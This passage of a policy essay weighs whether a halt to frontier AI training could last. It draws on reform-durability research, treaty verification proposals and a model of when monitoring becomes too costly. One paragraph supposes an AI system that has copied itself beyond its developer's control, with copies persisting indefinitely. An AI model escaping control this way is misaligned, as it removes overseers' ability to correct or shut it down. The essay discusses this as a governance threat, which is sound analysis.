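Governments could halt new training runs and the construction of data centres, and stop companies from selling access to models they keep private. The June 2026 directive took two such models offline within hours. But stopping a run would not destroy what the company had already trained, and companies could start using idle chips again as soon as the policy changed.

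A political reversal could not recall published weights or make researchers forget a published method. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that the developers of two leading open models could have used fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to work out about half of the new methods in those models. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

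But knowing a method isn't enough to build a better model with it. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so serious research still needs computing power that inspectors might notice. He guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems that could do the research themselves would weaken this estimate, because they are easy to copy and easier to hide than human researchers.

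A law would be no use against an AI system that had already copied itself beyond its developer's control, unless someone could find and shut down every copy. Unlike CFCs already in the air, which slowly break down, a working copy of an AI model can last indefinitely.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to major reforms after governments adopt them. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, writes that the book is about reforms that serve the general public without powerful interest groups behind them. A halt to AI would be such a reform. Kelman reports that these reforms last best if they change institutions or the way officials make policy.

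Two of Patashnik's cases show why some reforms last and others don't. In 1978 Congress deregulated American airlines and arranged to abolish the agency that had controlled their fares and routes. Airlines then built their networks around the new rules, so going back would have been expensive, and there was no longer an agency to manage it. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in return for lower rates, but the same committees and lobbyists remained. Within a few years Congress was raising rates and granting new tax breaks.

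Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask in advance whether a policy will produce self-reinforcing or self-undermining feedback. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is a good example of self-reinforcing feedback. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise to protect their new benefits. Medicare became a great political success, but it did not lead to the coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for.

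A halt to AI development would lack visible beneficiaries, like Medicare's patients, to defend it. If it worked, its main benefit would be preventing a disaster that voters would never see and opponents could say was never likely. Investors and companies would feel the costs every year. New Zealand's generational smoking ban had the same weakness, and a new government repealed it before it took effect.

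Patashnik's work suggests some ways to make a halt last. Congress could give a permanent agency the power to license training runs, so that the halt would continue if no one acted. Companies that audit AI developers or sell existing models might profit from the restrictions and defend them, as airlines came to defend deregulation. But an incumbent that supports the restrictions because they keep out new competitors is an unreliable ally, because it could also lobby for permission to train the next model itself.

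### Whether countries could verify a halt

To last, an international halt would also have to withstand countries' suspicions that others were cheating. The draft treaty from MIRI's researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid new training above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods could achieve the same capabilities with less computing power.

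Research is harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher, who also works at MIRI, lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. They include rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review companies' code, and auditors who work full time inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Another is a right to inspect any site at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention grants but no country has ever used.

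Some of these methods aren't ready. Inspectors would need to know that a company had shown them all its code, and that nobody had fooled the AI reviewing it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), there is also no practical way to prove what a company trained at the scale of the largest models, and there are almost no methods for governing how it runs a model afterwards. Governing that use matters because developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers have barely examined many questions about putting these methods into practice.

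Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors in data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. That would make verification feasible sooner, but it requires the kind of access that the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on in 1963.

Even a verified halt might weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models two countries that pause while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it cheated at the beginning, it would need 12 months to catch up, because its gains would slow as the gap closed and left it less to copy. After two years of pause, it would have enough extra chips to catch up in 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond.

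In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. Gan says the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact number of months. The model also assumes that countries keep adding chips throughout the pause, so a treaty that limited chip production too would delay the point at which monitoring becomes too expensive.

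### How preparation and executive power could help

Optimists can reply that past delays are a poor guide because people spent much of that time collecting evidence and drafting rules, which can be done before an alarm. For example, governments had already scheduled the ozone talks when the hole became public. In the fast invented example, the chance that a reversal comes first would rise from 14 to 22 percent if the initial delay were cut from two years to six months. Draft treaties and research on verification are preparation of this kind, though they cannot create the political will.

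Presidents can also act faster than legislatures or treaty negotiators. In late November, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. The restrictions aim to keep computing power from China, but a president could use the same powers to slow AI in general. Some chips still get past the restrictions. A day later, the site relayed a report that Nvidia chips the United States had not approved for export to China were running in at least two data centres there.

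Faster reversals tend to be less durable. The White House ended both Biden's reporting rules and the June directive without needing a vote in Congress. An emergency order could still allow time to reach an international agreement, and Lifland and colleagues favour a pause for that reason. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium was meant to do the same, but it collapsed two years before the test ban treaty.
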